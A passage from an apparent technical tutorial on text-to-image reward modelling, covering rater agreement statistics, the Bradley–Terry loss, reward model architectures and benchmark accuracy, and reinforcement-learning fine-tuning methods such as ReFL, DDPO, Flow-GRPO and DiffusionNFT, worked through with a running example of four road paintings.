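Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. With two equally popular answers, 68% agreement gives a $\kappa$ of 0.36. For the three annotators who agreed 83.8% of the time, $\kappa$ was only 0.49. This is partly because $\kappa$ counts a tie as a third answer, while the percentage leaves out every pair that either person called a tie.

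### Why a predictor can agree with people better than they agree with each other

Suppose every rater picks the majority's favourite 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters both pick it 64% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8$) and both pick the other picture 4% of the time ($0.2 \times 0.2$), so they agree 68% of the time. A program that always picks the majority's favourite matches any one rater 80% of the time, which is the best possible. It therefore predicts a rater's choice better than another rater does, even if it detects nothing in the pictures that raters miss. This makes it less surprising when researchers claim that a reward model predicts preferences better than people do, as Kirstain and colleagues do for theirs.

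Some pairs are harder to judge than others. In HPD v2, raters matched the average ranking 85.0% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, the same arithmetic would give 74.5% agreement between two raters, which is below the reported 78.1%. A mixture of easy and hard pairs would produce this pattern. For example, if raters side with the majority 98% of the time on half the pairs and 72% on the other half, they side with it 85% of the time overall, and two raters agree on about 78% of pairs.

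### Carelessness, unclear questions and taste

Raters could agree 68% of the time on the sunset (C) against the rainy road (D) for at least three reasons. Perhaps they all prefer C but click the wrong picture one time in five because they are tired or in a hurry. In the example rater logs in the *HPSv3* supplement, the fastest choices took about one second.

Raters may also disagree because the question is unclear. If the instruction is to pick the better picture, four-fifths of them may look for the more beautiful one and choose C, while the rest look for the more Impressionist one and choose D. ImageReward's raters had a related problem. Many prompts named Western artists and styles they didn't know, and they worked with machine translations into Chinese. Under the instructions, they had to look up unfamiliar words but could leave some unresolved.

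Or four-fifths of people like C better, one-fifth like D better, and all of them would give the same answer next week.

An agreement rate of 68% could come from carelessness, differing tastes, or different readings of the question, and adding raters would only measure the rate more precisely. Showing each person the same pair a second time would identify carelessness, because careless raters would agree with themselves only 68% of the time, while people with a settled taste or a settled reading of the question would repeat their answer. Making the question more precise then separates the other two explanations. If everyone has to pick the more beautiful picture, only the disagreement that came from taste remains.

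Researchers have used parts of this design. Zhao and colleagues included 30 repeated pairs in each expert's work, and the experts gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. An expert choosing between two options would repeat their answer about 78.3% of the time if they departed from their usual choice about one time in eight. So some of the disagreement between experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency, even though they had to look at each pair for at least ten seconds.

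Narrow questions have a less certain effect on agreement. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators judged only which of two pictures better matched the prompt, and the average $\kappa$ between two annotators was 0.681. But each pair set a correct picture against one that was typical but wrong, so the answer was unusually clear. Annotators can still disagree about a narrow question when the pictures are more ordinary. In *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), they graded how well each of 40,000 images matched its prompt, and for a quarter of the images their grades were a point or more apart. Where the gap reached two points, the team increased the number of annotators from three to six, which steadies the average but doesn't explain why the first three disagreed.

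Another approach is to follow one person across many pictures. Someone who rejects C because they dislike vivid colour will probably reject other vivid pictures too, while random slips form no such pattern. Pick-a-Pic's data includes anonymous user numbers, so each person's choices can be tracked. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes the 631 users with the most comparisons, fits a personal reward to each one's choices, and tests it on 50 held-out choices. If a personal reward predicts these better than a shared one does, that is evidence of stable individual preferences, although a user who consistently interprets the question in their own way would produce the same result.

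Screening raters by how well they agree with a reference group, as ImageReward and HPD v3 did, removes both careless people and people with unusual taste. Wu and colleagues were more careful to avoid this, and hired some candidates who did badly on the entry test if they could explain their choices. For HPD v3, Ma and colleagues also filtered the pairs their own raters had judged, training only on those with a confidence above 95%, so close calls such as A against B would mostly drop out of that part of the data. They did not apply this filter to the pairs they added from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney users.

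### The objection that preferences are not fixed

All of this assumes that raters already have a preference, which the rating reports more or less accurately. An objection is that people often form a preference only when someone asks, and that how they are asked affects what they prefer. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Bansal, Dang and Grover in which ratings and rankings by the same annotators disagreed on a substantial fraction of items. The time raters spend may also matter. A viewer needs a moment to find the road in D, and in the two examples in the *HPSv3* supplement, raters took about six and ten seconds on average to decide. The experts on Chinese painting typically took more than 20 seconds.

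An average doesn't show whether raters disagree with one another or each rater's choice varies from day to day. If C gets six votes out of ten, six people could firmly prefer C and four firmly prefer D, or all ten could be people who would each choose C on six days out of ten. The repeated pairs in Zhao and colleagues' study don't distinguish these cases either, because they came back within the same phase of work, sometimes after only ten other pairs. They test whether a preference lasts through a session, not whether it lasts for years, as it would need to for a picture on a wall.

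The objection is weaker where raters waver at random, because averaging cancels out random wavering. When Zhao and colleagues left out one of the five experts, the ranking from the other four had an average correlation of 0.975 with the full panel's. But averaging can't correct an influence that pushes all raters the same way. If people favour bright pictures when they look quickly, a thousand hurried raters will prefer C to D by a large majority, and they will do so again if they see the pair a second time.

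## How comparisons become a reward model

The standard way to train a reward model on pairwise comparisons uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose 100 people compare the avenue of poplars (A) with the snowy lane (B), and 75 pick A. The odds in favour of A are 3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every picture has a strength $s$, a positive number, and that the odds between two pictures are the ratio of their strengths. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, A wins with probability $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. If we define the score as the logarithm of the strength, $r = \ln s$, this becomes

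$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50%, and a large gap into one close to 100%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, here $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

Suppose B beats the sunset (C) in 60 of 100 choices. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the gap is $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. Gaps add, so A is ahead of C by $\ln 3 + \ln 1.5 = \ln 4.5$, about 1.50. Even if nobody has compared A with C, the model predicts that A beats C in about 82 of 100 choices.

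The scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to all of them does not change any prediction. Because people compare pictures made for the same prompt, a network could even add a different amount for each prompt and fit the choices equally well. So a picture of a road that scores 8 is not necessarily better than a picture of a giraffe that scores 6.

### The training loss

The best scores are those that make the recorded choices most probable. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the usual training loss:

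$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_w, c) - r_\phi(x_l, c)\big)\big]$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model with its adjustable numbers $\phi$, $x_w$ is the picture the rater chose, $x_l$ is the one they rejected, $c$ is the prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all recorded choices. If the chosen picture scores 1.10 higher than the rejected one, the loss for that choice is 0.29. If it scores 1.10 lower, the loss is 1.39. With 75 votes for A and 25 for B, increasing A's lead lowers the loss on the 75 votes and raises it on the 25, and the two effects balance when the lead is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

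Most training pairs have only one vote, so there is no opposing vote to limit the gap between the two scores, and widening it always lowers the loss. The scores usually stay moderate because the network uses the same parameters for many similar pairs, some of which raters decided the other way. But when Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with a Bradley–Terry-style objective in *Think Before You Score*, the scores of preferred pictures kept rising and those of rejected pictures kept falling, even for pairs already in the right order. They switched to an objective that credits the model for scoring the preferred picture higher by a set margin and gives no extra credit for a wider gap.

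### When the choices don't fit

Suppose 100 people do compare A with C, and they split 50 to 50 instead of the predicted 82 to 18. Chance is unlikely to explain the 32-vote difference. With 100 votes per pair, the prediction and the result could each easily be off by ten or so, but together those errors would account for only about 20 votes.

No set of scores fits all three results. The scores with the lowest loss imply that A beats B in 63 of 100 choices, A beats C in 62, and C beats B in 52. Each of these figures differs from the actual count by about 12 votes, and the last ranks the sunset (C) above the snowy lane (B), although 60 of 100 people preferred the snowy lane.

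The model went wrong because it places all pictures on one scale. People may have preferred A to B for its colour and B to C for its restraint, but neither reason shows whether they would prefer A to C. The model also gives a picture the same score regardless of what is next to it. The orange and violet strokes of A might look rich beside grey snow and dull beside a bright sunset.

A worse problem arises when majority preferences form a cycle. If majorities preferred A to B and B to C, but 60 of 100 people preferred C to A, any ranking of the three pictures would contradict at least one majority. This can happen even if each rater is consistent, because the votes combine different tastes.

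### What the network is made of

The formula doesn't specify how a network computes a score from a picture. Early reward models started from networks that already related pictures to text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. Each outputs a list of numbers, and training makes an image's list similar to the list for its own caption and different from the lists for other captions. PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, and HPSv2, from Wu and colleagues, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. ImageReward uses BLIP, another network trained on images and captions.

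For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues used Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. It processes the image and the prompt together, and a small added network turns its internal features into a score. The team trained both the model and the added network on 1.5 million image pairs. On test pairs from HPD v3, the result picked the preferred image 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.5% for CLIP trained under the same conditions. A two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL scored 66.3% and did worse than CLIP on the other three test sets, so a vision-language model doesn't always outperform CLIP.

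HPSv3 also changes the loss. The network outputs a bell curve for each picture instead of a single score, and the predicted probability that one picture is preferred to the other is an average over both curves. When the curves are wide, the prediction moves towards 50%, which suits pairs where raters were unsure or made mistakes. The gain over the ordinary loss was modest, at 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points depending on the test set.

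In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a reward model out of an image generator. A generator must somehow represent composition, texture and the match with the prompt to produce them, so the same features might help to judge them. The method mixes half a percent of noise into the compressed version of a finished picture, because the generator learned from noisy pictures. It then runs the generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, on the result and collects features from four of the generator's 38 layers. A small network turns these features into a score.

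Accuracy on HPD v3 was 72.3% with the generator frozen and only the small network trained. Training the generator's layers as well raised it to 77.6%, slightly above HPSv3, which was trained on the same mixture of data. If the generator being trained on the scores uses the same compressed format, nothing has to be expanded into pixels, and a score takes 54 milliseconds, compared with 89 for HPSv3. Scoring an ordinary image file takes 154 milliseconds.

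A reasoning reward model writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict. Bai and colleagues' model writes yes-or-no checks for the particular prompt and picture, answers them, sums up the answers under prompt match, visual quality and beauty, and then gives a score. The model in *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes two pictures at once. It writes criteria with weights that add up to 1, scores both pictures from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and prefers the one with the higher weighted total.

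For the country road, suppose the criteria are brushwork, light and composition, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rainy road (D) gets marks of 4, 2 and 3, and the sunset (C) gets 2, 4 and 3. D wins by 3.2 to 2.8. If the model had given light 0.5 and brushwork 0.3, C would have won by the same margin. A developer can see this trade-off in the reasoning and disagree with it, which is hard to do with a bare score.

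The written reasons may not match the raters' own. To make training examples, Kan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each pair along with the human choice, had it write criteria and marks, and threw out any example whose marks contradicted the choice. *RationalRewards* (2026) also trains on explanations anchored to known preferences. Its eight-billion-parameter model beat every open score-only reward model on three test sets, so explanations written after the fact can still be useful for prediction.

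### Scoring one picture or comparing two

A reward model that scores each picture separately needs much less computation in training than one that compares pictures in pairs. Yang and colleagues had their generator produce pictures in groups of 16. Scoring a group takes 16 runs of the reward model. Comparing every pair takes 120 runs, or 240 if the judge has to compare each pair in both orders, and each run takes longer if the judge writes out its reasoning.

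Each pair must be judged in both orders because of position bias. According to *ReCAST* (2026), machine judges systematically favour the option that comes first. *AesRM* (2026) tested this on videos and found that UniRM, a general pairwise reward model, gave contradictory verdicts on 29.9% of pairs in one test set and 10.4% in another when the two videos were swapped. The rate may be different for still images, but guarding against the bias is common there too. For example, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) has its judge compare every pair of images in both orders and combines the verdicts. This stops position from favouring either generator, but a pair with contradictory verdicts remains undecided. Scoring each image separately avoids the problem because there is no order.

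A judge that sees both pictures together can pick up differences that separate grades miss. Kao and colleagues tested the same open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, both ways on the text-to-image part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2). It chose the right picture in 59.4% of pairs when it compared the two pictures and in 26.5% when it graded them one at a time. The grading result is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because of ties. A second grading figure, 58.0%, appears to leave out tied pairs. If so, the model gave both pictures the same grade more than half the time. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a smaller gap for a larger model. Averaged over MMRB2's four tasks, only one of which is text-to-image, that model reached 59.9% when grading separately and 64.6% when comparing.

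Comparing pairs also avoids the Bradley–Terry assumptions. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or mark A down only when it is next to C. But training still needs one number for each picture. A developer might use the share of comparisons that each picture wins within its group, but in a cycle of three each picture wins half, so the generator learns nothing from the cycle.

### Accuracy on held-out choices

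The usual test counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the picture that people chose, using pairs it was not trained on. The table combines results from Ma and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Kan and colleagues, and Bai and colleagues. Figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

| Reward model | Pictures per run | ImageReward test set | HPD v2 | HPD v3 | MMRB2, text-to-image |
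|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | one | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 | – |
| PickScore (2023) | one | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 57.6 |
| HPSv2 (2023) | one | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 55.0 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | one | 66.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 60.2 |
| DiT-Reward (2026) | one | 67.0 | 85.6 | 77.6 | – |
| Thinking Reward Model (2026) | one | – | – | – | 67.9 |
| RubricRM, larger version (2026) | two | – | – | – | 72.0 |
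| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge (2026) | two | – | – | – | 74.4 |

The columns differ so much because their pairs differ. On the ImageReward test set, no model gets far beyond 67%, and it's hard to say how much better a perfect model could do. Two of that project's hired raters agreed on only 65.3% of pairs. If every pair were equally hard, that would put the limit at about 78%. If some pairs were obvious and raters chose at random on the rest, the limit would be about 65%, and today's models would already have reached it.

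Disagreement among raters can't explain the errors on MMRB2, because Hu and colleagues kept only pairs on which people clearly agreed. The best model in the table still gets a quarter of them wrong. This overstates the error rate on everyday pairs, since they also removed the pairs that machine judges found easy. The figure for the Thinking Reward Model leaves out pairs that it scored as ties, which makes the model look a little better than it is.

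Unclear or wrong labels can lower a reward model's test score by about ten percentage points. Kan and colleagues had three experts relabel GenAI-Bench, another public test set, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. HPSv3's score rose from 70.9% to 81.0%, and RubricRM's from 74.1% to 84.5%.

Other teams can't always reproduce published figures. Ma and colleagues report 72.8% for HPSv3 on the Pick-a-Pic test set. Yang and colleagues ran the released version under that test's official procedure and got 65.1%, which is below the 70.5% of the much older PickScore. Whether HPSv3 beats PickScore therefore depends on which measurement is right, though Yang and colleagues at least tested the version that other people can download.

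### Pictures unlike the rated ones

Held-out pairs usually come from the same generators and the same kinds of prompt as the training pairs. Accuracy drops when the generators or prompts differ. PickScore falls from 79.8% on HPD v2 to 65.6% on HPD v3, which adds newer generators. HPSv3, which was trained on pairs like those in HPD v3, gets 76.9% there but only 60.2% on MMRB2.

A network can lower its training loss by relying on any feature that usually goes with the chosen picture, whether or not people chose the picture for that feature. In a collection of pictures from older generators, most blurred pictures are bad ones. A network that learned to score blurred pictures lower would judge most of those pairs correctly, but it would also mark down D for brushstrokes that a painter of such a scene would have wanted.

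Su and colleagues designed a test to expose these shortcuts. They gave the reward model one picture with two captions, one correct and one wrong, so the picture's beauty couldn't affect which caption scored higher. When the captions differed only in where things were, such as "above" instead of "below", ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored between 50% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. HPSv3 scored 85.9%, but Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model not trained on preferences, scored 97.0%. Averaged over all the tests of this kind, HPSv3 scored 76.5% and Qwen2.5-VL 89.4%.

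Su and colleagues conclude that learning preferences damaged HPSv3's ability to understand pictures. Their comparison is imperfect because they treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's starting point, whereas Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL. But Su and colleagues also saw the damage when they fine-tuned a small model on ImageReward's pairs. Their remedy is to mix in training pairs that have one picture and two captions. Any part of the score that reflects only the picture's looks then cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the loss depends only on how well each caption fits. With about a quarter of such pairs in the mix, their model reached 66.3% on the ImageReward test set, close to HPSv3, and kept much more of its ability to understand pictures.

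Training a generator makes the problem harder, because the generator produces pictures that no rater has seen and training pushes it towards those with high scores. To address this, *HPSv3++* (2026) retrains HPSv3 on preferences about pictures from stronger generators and on unrated pictures made during reinforcement learning.

### Do the scores punish detail?

In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (ICCV 2025) reported that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give lower scores to richly detailed pictures. They had a language model add details of style, light and texture to 800 prompts, then generated pictures from both the original and the expanded prompts with six models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1-dev.

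The enriched pictures got lower average scores from CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore for all six generators. ImageReward's average fell from 0.188 to −0.078 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.982 to 0.967 for FLUX.1-dev. The average score from an aesthetic predictor that receives only the picture, not the prompt, rose for every generator, for example from 6.446 to 6.857 for Stable Diffusion XL.

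The explanation is that CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and detail that the caption doesn't mention makes the match worse. Ba and colleagues approximate the score for a picture $v$ and a text $t$ as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

where $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v;t)$ is the part of it that the picture shows, and $I(v|t)$ is everything else in the picture. Say the prompt contains 4 units of information and the picture shows all of them. With 5 further units of detail the score is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 9}$, or 0.67. With 12 it is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 16}$, or 0.5. The prompt for the country road mentions neither poppies nor a sunset, so on this account C would lose points for having them, and the nearly empty snowy lane would do well.

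This is a plausible flaw, but the evidence that it conflicts with human taste is weaker than the headline result suggests. No raters compared the plain and enriched pictures, and the team counted the enriched ones as better because of how it had made them. In a second test, the team compared pictures that Pick-a-Pic users had preferred with enriched pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a much stronger generator. CLIP scored the enriched picture higher in only 52.8% of pairs and ImageReward in 58.0%, but HPSv2 did so in 71.6% and PickScore in 75.4%. Training on human choices seems to have removed a good part of the bias, at least when the richer picture is also better made.

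The team's replacement, which caps the reward for matching the prompt and adds a separate score for the picture alone, scored the enriched picture higher in 100% of pairs. I would expect the same result from any network that had learned to recognise the output of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, because that model generated all the enriched pictures in the replacement's training data.

On pairs that people had judged, it was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.8% for PickScore, which had the advantage of being tested on data from the same dataset it was trained on.

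The best support comes from a small study in which ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred pictures from the generator trained on the new score over pictures from the one trained on PickScore in 71.4% of cases.

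## How a reward model changes the generator

A reward model only outputs scores, which a training program has to turn into small changes to the generator's parameters $\theta$. Methods for doing this use the scores in quite different ways. For the examples below, suppose a reward model gives the rainy road (D) 0.2, the snowy lane (B) 0.4, the avenue of poplars (A) 0.6 and the sunset (C) 0.8.

### Fine-tuning on the best-rated pictures

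The simplest method generates several pictures for each prompt, discards those that score below a threshold, and trains the generator on the rest with the ordinary denoising objective, as if they came from the original collection. With a threshold of 0.7, only C survives. Black and colleagues also describe a softer version, which keeps every picture but multiplies its denoising error by a weight:

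$$w(x_0, c) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(k\, r(x_0, c)\big)$$

$k$ sets how steeply the weights rise with reward, and $Z$ rescales the weights. With $k = 5$ and $Z$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1, C gets a weight of 0.64, A 0.24, B 0.09 and D 0.03.

This weighting works with any reward, and the training code hardly changes. But no weight is negative, so D remains an example to imitate, and the generator moves away from it only because the other pictures have larger weights. The theoretical justification is also weak, because it requires the exact probability of a picture, and the denoising error gives only a bound on it. In Black and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning reached higher rewards than weighting did with the same number of scored pictures.

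### Sending the gradient back through the last steps

Because a reward model is a neural network, it can supply a gradient as well as a score. The gradient shows how the score would change if each number in the picture rose slightly. The program can trace it back through the generator's calculations to the parameters that produced the picture. Xu and colleagues, who built ImageReward, use these gradients in a method called Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL).

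Tracing the gradient through a whole run takes a great deal of memory, and the gradient can grow out of control along the way. ReFL therefore covers only a late part of the run. Xu and colleagues had the network predict the clean picture at each of 40 steps and scored the predictions. Up to step 15 they all scored low, and from about step 30 good and bad pictures were clearly distinguishable. So ReFL picks a random step among the last ten, runs the generator up to that point without recording the calculations, and records one further step. It then jumps to the predicted clean picture $\hat{x}_0$, scores it, and sends the gradient back through the recorded step. The loss is

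$$L_{\text{reward}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi\big(r(\hat{x}_0, c)\big)\big]$$

where $\varphi$ converts a high reward into a low loss and $\lambda$, set to 0.001, keeps the adjustments small. When the team always used the very last step, training became unstable and the results were bad. ReFL also alternates these updates with ordinary denoising training on real images, which slows the generator's overfitting to the reward model.

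ReFL needs a reward with a gradient, so the reward can't be file size or the output of a program that counts bicycles. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that ReFL can only tune the denoising steps where little noise is left. By then the layout of a picture is mostly settled, so ReFL could make the sunset in C redder but could hardly move the road.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in different ways, using ImageReward as the reward each time, and had people compare the resulting versions with the original. Dataset filtering trains on good pictures and adds the words "Weird image" to the captions of bad ones. RAFT fine-tunes on the generator's highest-scoring pictures and can repeat this for several rounds. The table gives each version's win rate against the original.

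| Method | Prompts from real users | Deliberately difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |

RAFT got worse with every round, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting and to the limited quality of the pictures it trains on. They invented ReFL, and their comparison gave every method the same learning rate and one pass through the data. The other methods might have done better with settings of their own.

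### Treating denoising as a chain of decisions

Nobody can compute the exact probability that a diffusion model will produce a particular finished picture. A single step is much easier, because the program draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a bell curve centred on the network's output. Black and colleagues' method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), uses these step probabilities. If $J$ is the average reward and $x_t$ the picture with $t$ steps to go, the direction that increases $J$ is

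$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(x_0, c)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that makes a step more likely. The program makes this change for every step of a run, in proportion to the reward of the finished picture. A step that contributed nothing to the picture therefore gets the same credit as one that determined its quality. These errors average out over many runs, because useless steps appear in bad runs as often as in good ones.

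DDPO needs no gradient from the reward, so the reward can be an image's file size as well as a neural network's output. Training requires many generated images, and the generator must occasionally succeed. The base model never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", and Black and colleagues think this prompt improved only because training on other prompts carried over to it.

Each step of a flow model has only one possible outcome, so there are no alternatives for training to make more or less likely. *Flow-GRPO* solves this by adding fresh noise at every step during training and correcting the network's direction to compensate, so that the pictures at each stage keep the same overall distribution. With too little added noise, the reward rose slowly, while too much degraded the pictures so badly that they earned no reward.

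*Flow-GRPO* also generates its training pictures in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times faster. These pictures have blurred details and shifted colours, but the method only needs to compare their quality with one another.

### The group-relative calculation

All four road pictures have positive rewards. With DDPO's formula as written, training would push up the probability of each of them, D included, and the common part of the push would cancel out only over many samples. *Flow-GRPO* removes it by comparing each picture with others made for the same prompt. This technique, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from language models. For picture $i$ in a group, the program calculates an advantage:

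$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The four rewards have a mean of 0.5, so the differences from the mean are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Their squares average 0.05, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.224. Dividing by it gives

| Picture | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy road (D) | 0.2 | −1.34 |
| Snowy lane (B) | 0.4 | −0.45 |
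| Avenue of poplars (A) | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Sunset (C) | 0.8 | 1.34 |

Training now makes the steps that led to C and A more likely and those that led to B and D less likely.

The advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group, so rewards of 5.2, 5.4, 5.6 and 5.8 would give the same advantages. This suits Bradley–Terry scores, which have no fixed zero, but it also means that training reinforces the best of four pictures even when all four are bad.

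The advantages also don't reflect the overall size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 also give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the generator's update is just as strong when the reward model barely distinguishes the pictures, and that update may be mostly noise. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

The program reuses each group for several updates, during which the generator moves away from the version that made the pictures. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a step under the current generator divided by its probability under that earlier version. For each step, GRPO maximizes

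$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. Once a step towards C is $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, making it more likely brings no further gain. This limits how much a single group can change the generator.

*Flow-GRPO* used groups of 24 pictures and trained on 24 GPUs. It compared GRPO with reward weighting, fine-tuning on the best picture in each group, and preference optimization on the best and worst pictures. GRPO clearly outperformed all three on both object checks and PickScore.

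In *SPROUT*, Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026) found that generating and scoring images took about 56% of each training round in their experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Nearly all of this work is wasted when the images in a group receive equal rewards. Their method predicts from a prompt's text how much its group will change the generator, and favours prompts with high predictions. With it, a group-based method reached its usual final score in about 44% of the rounds it otherwise needed.

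### The penalty for moving away from the base model

Suppose the base model produces the four roads equally often, for an average reward of 0.5. A generator that produced only C would average 0.8, the maximum, so training that maximizes only the average reward pushes the generator to stop producing the other three. This would happen even if the reward model were perfectly accurate. The reward model also becomes less reliable as the generator moves towards pictures that no one has rated.

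For both reasons, *Flow-GRPO* subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each step of the generator and of the base model is a bell curve of the same width, so the divergence depends only on the distance between their centres. For one step it comes to

$$D_{\text{KL}} = w_t\, \big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c) \big\|^2$$

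where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's output and $w_t$ depends only on the step and the amount of added noise. The program maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times the penalty. In the ideal case, the best generator under this rule is

$$p^*(x_0 \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\, \exp\big(r(x_0, c)/\beta\big)$$

With $\beta = 0.2$, C would make up 64% of the roads, A 24%, B 9% and D 3%. A larger $\beta$ would keep the shares closer to equal, and a smaller one would leave almost nothing but C.

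The experiments showed both dangers. Training on GenEval's object checks raised accuracy to 0.95 with or without the penalty. But an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 for the base model to 2.77 without the penalty, and only to 4.01 with it. Training on PickScore without the penalty did not lower the quality measure, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The penalty prevented this loss of variety and lowered PickScore only slightly, from 23.41 to 23.31.

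Penalizing the model for moving away from the base model makes training slower. Stopping early would take less compute, but *Flow-GRPO* found that it is not equivalent, since training with the penalty eventually reached the same high reward as training without it and kept the image quality. The penalty measures only distance from the base model, so it penalizes an improvement as much as an equally large change for the worse.

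### Two predictions and a weighted loss

GRPO has to store every intermediate picture of a run and can only use samplers that add noise at each step. Zheng and colleagues' method, DiffusionNFT, avoids both. It generates a group of pictures in any way the developer likes and keeps only the finished ones. It then turns each reward into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{Z},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

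If the scaling factor $Z$ is 0.3, the weights are 0 for D, 1/3 for B, 2/3 for A and 1 for C.

The program adds static to the finished pictures, as in ordinary training, and the network predicts the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$. From its output $v_\theta$ and the output $v_{\text{old}}$ of the version that made the pictures, the program forms two predictions:

$$v^+ = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta$$

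The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{r}\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-\tilde{r})\,\|v^- - v\|^2\big]$$

When $b = 1$, $v^+$ is the new output, and $v^-$ is its mirror image on the other side of the old output. Only the first term counts for C, so training moves the output towards the velocity that leads to C. Only the second term counts for D, so training moves the mirror image towards the velocity that leads to D, which moves the real output away from that velocity.

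For intermediate weights, the two terms compete. Taken alone, each picture's loss is smallest when the output has moved a fraction $2\tilde{r} - 1$ of the way from its old value to the picture's velocity. This fraction is 1 for C, 1/3 for A, −1/3 for B and −1 for D, where a negative value means the output moves in the opposite direction. A picture with an average reward has a weight of 1/2 and leaves the generator unchanged.

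Without the negative term, rewards collapsed almost at once, although training only on good answers works fairly well for language models. Training also collapsed when the version that generates images immediately copied every update from the trained version, so it copies them after a delay.

In direct comparisons on four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. It raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because DiffusionNFT doesn't use classifier-free guidance, which raises the same base model's score to 0.63.

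Zheng and colleagues also trained the generator on five rewards together, and it improved on three automatic scores not used in training. Its ImageReward score, for example, rose from 0.85 with guidance to 1.49 without it. These gains are weaker evidence of better pictures than they seem, because the training rewards included PickScore and HPSv2.1, and all these scorers learned from similar human ratings.

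### Learning from pairs without a reward model

All these methods need a reward for every new picture. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual method, training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning, as unstable and computationally demanding. It requires several large networks and new pictures for each update, and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which also comes from language models, trains the generator directly on the human choices.

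The derivation starts from the ideal generator under the KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x_0, c) = \beta \ln \frac{p^*(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

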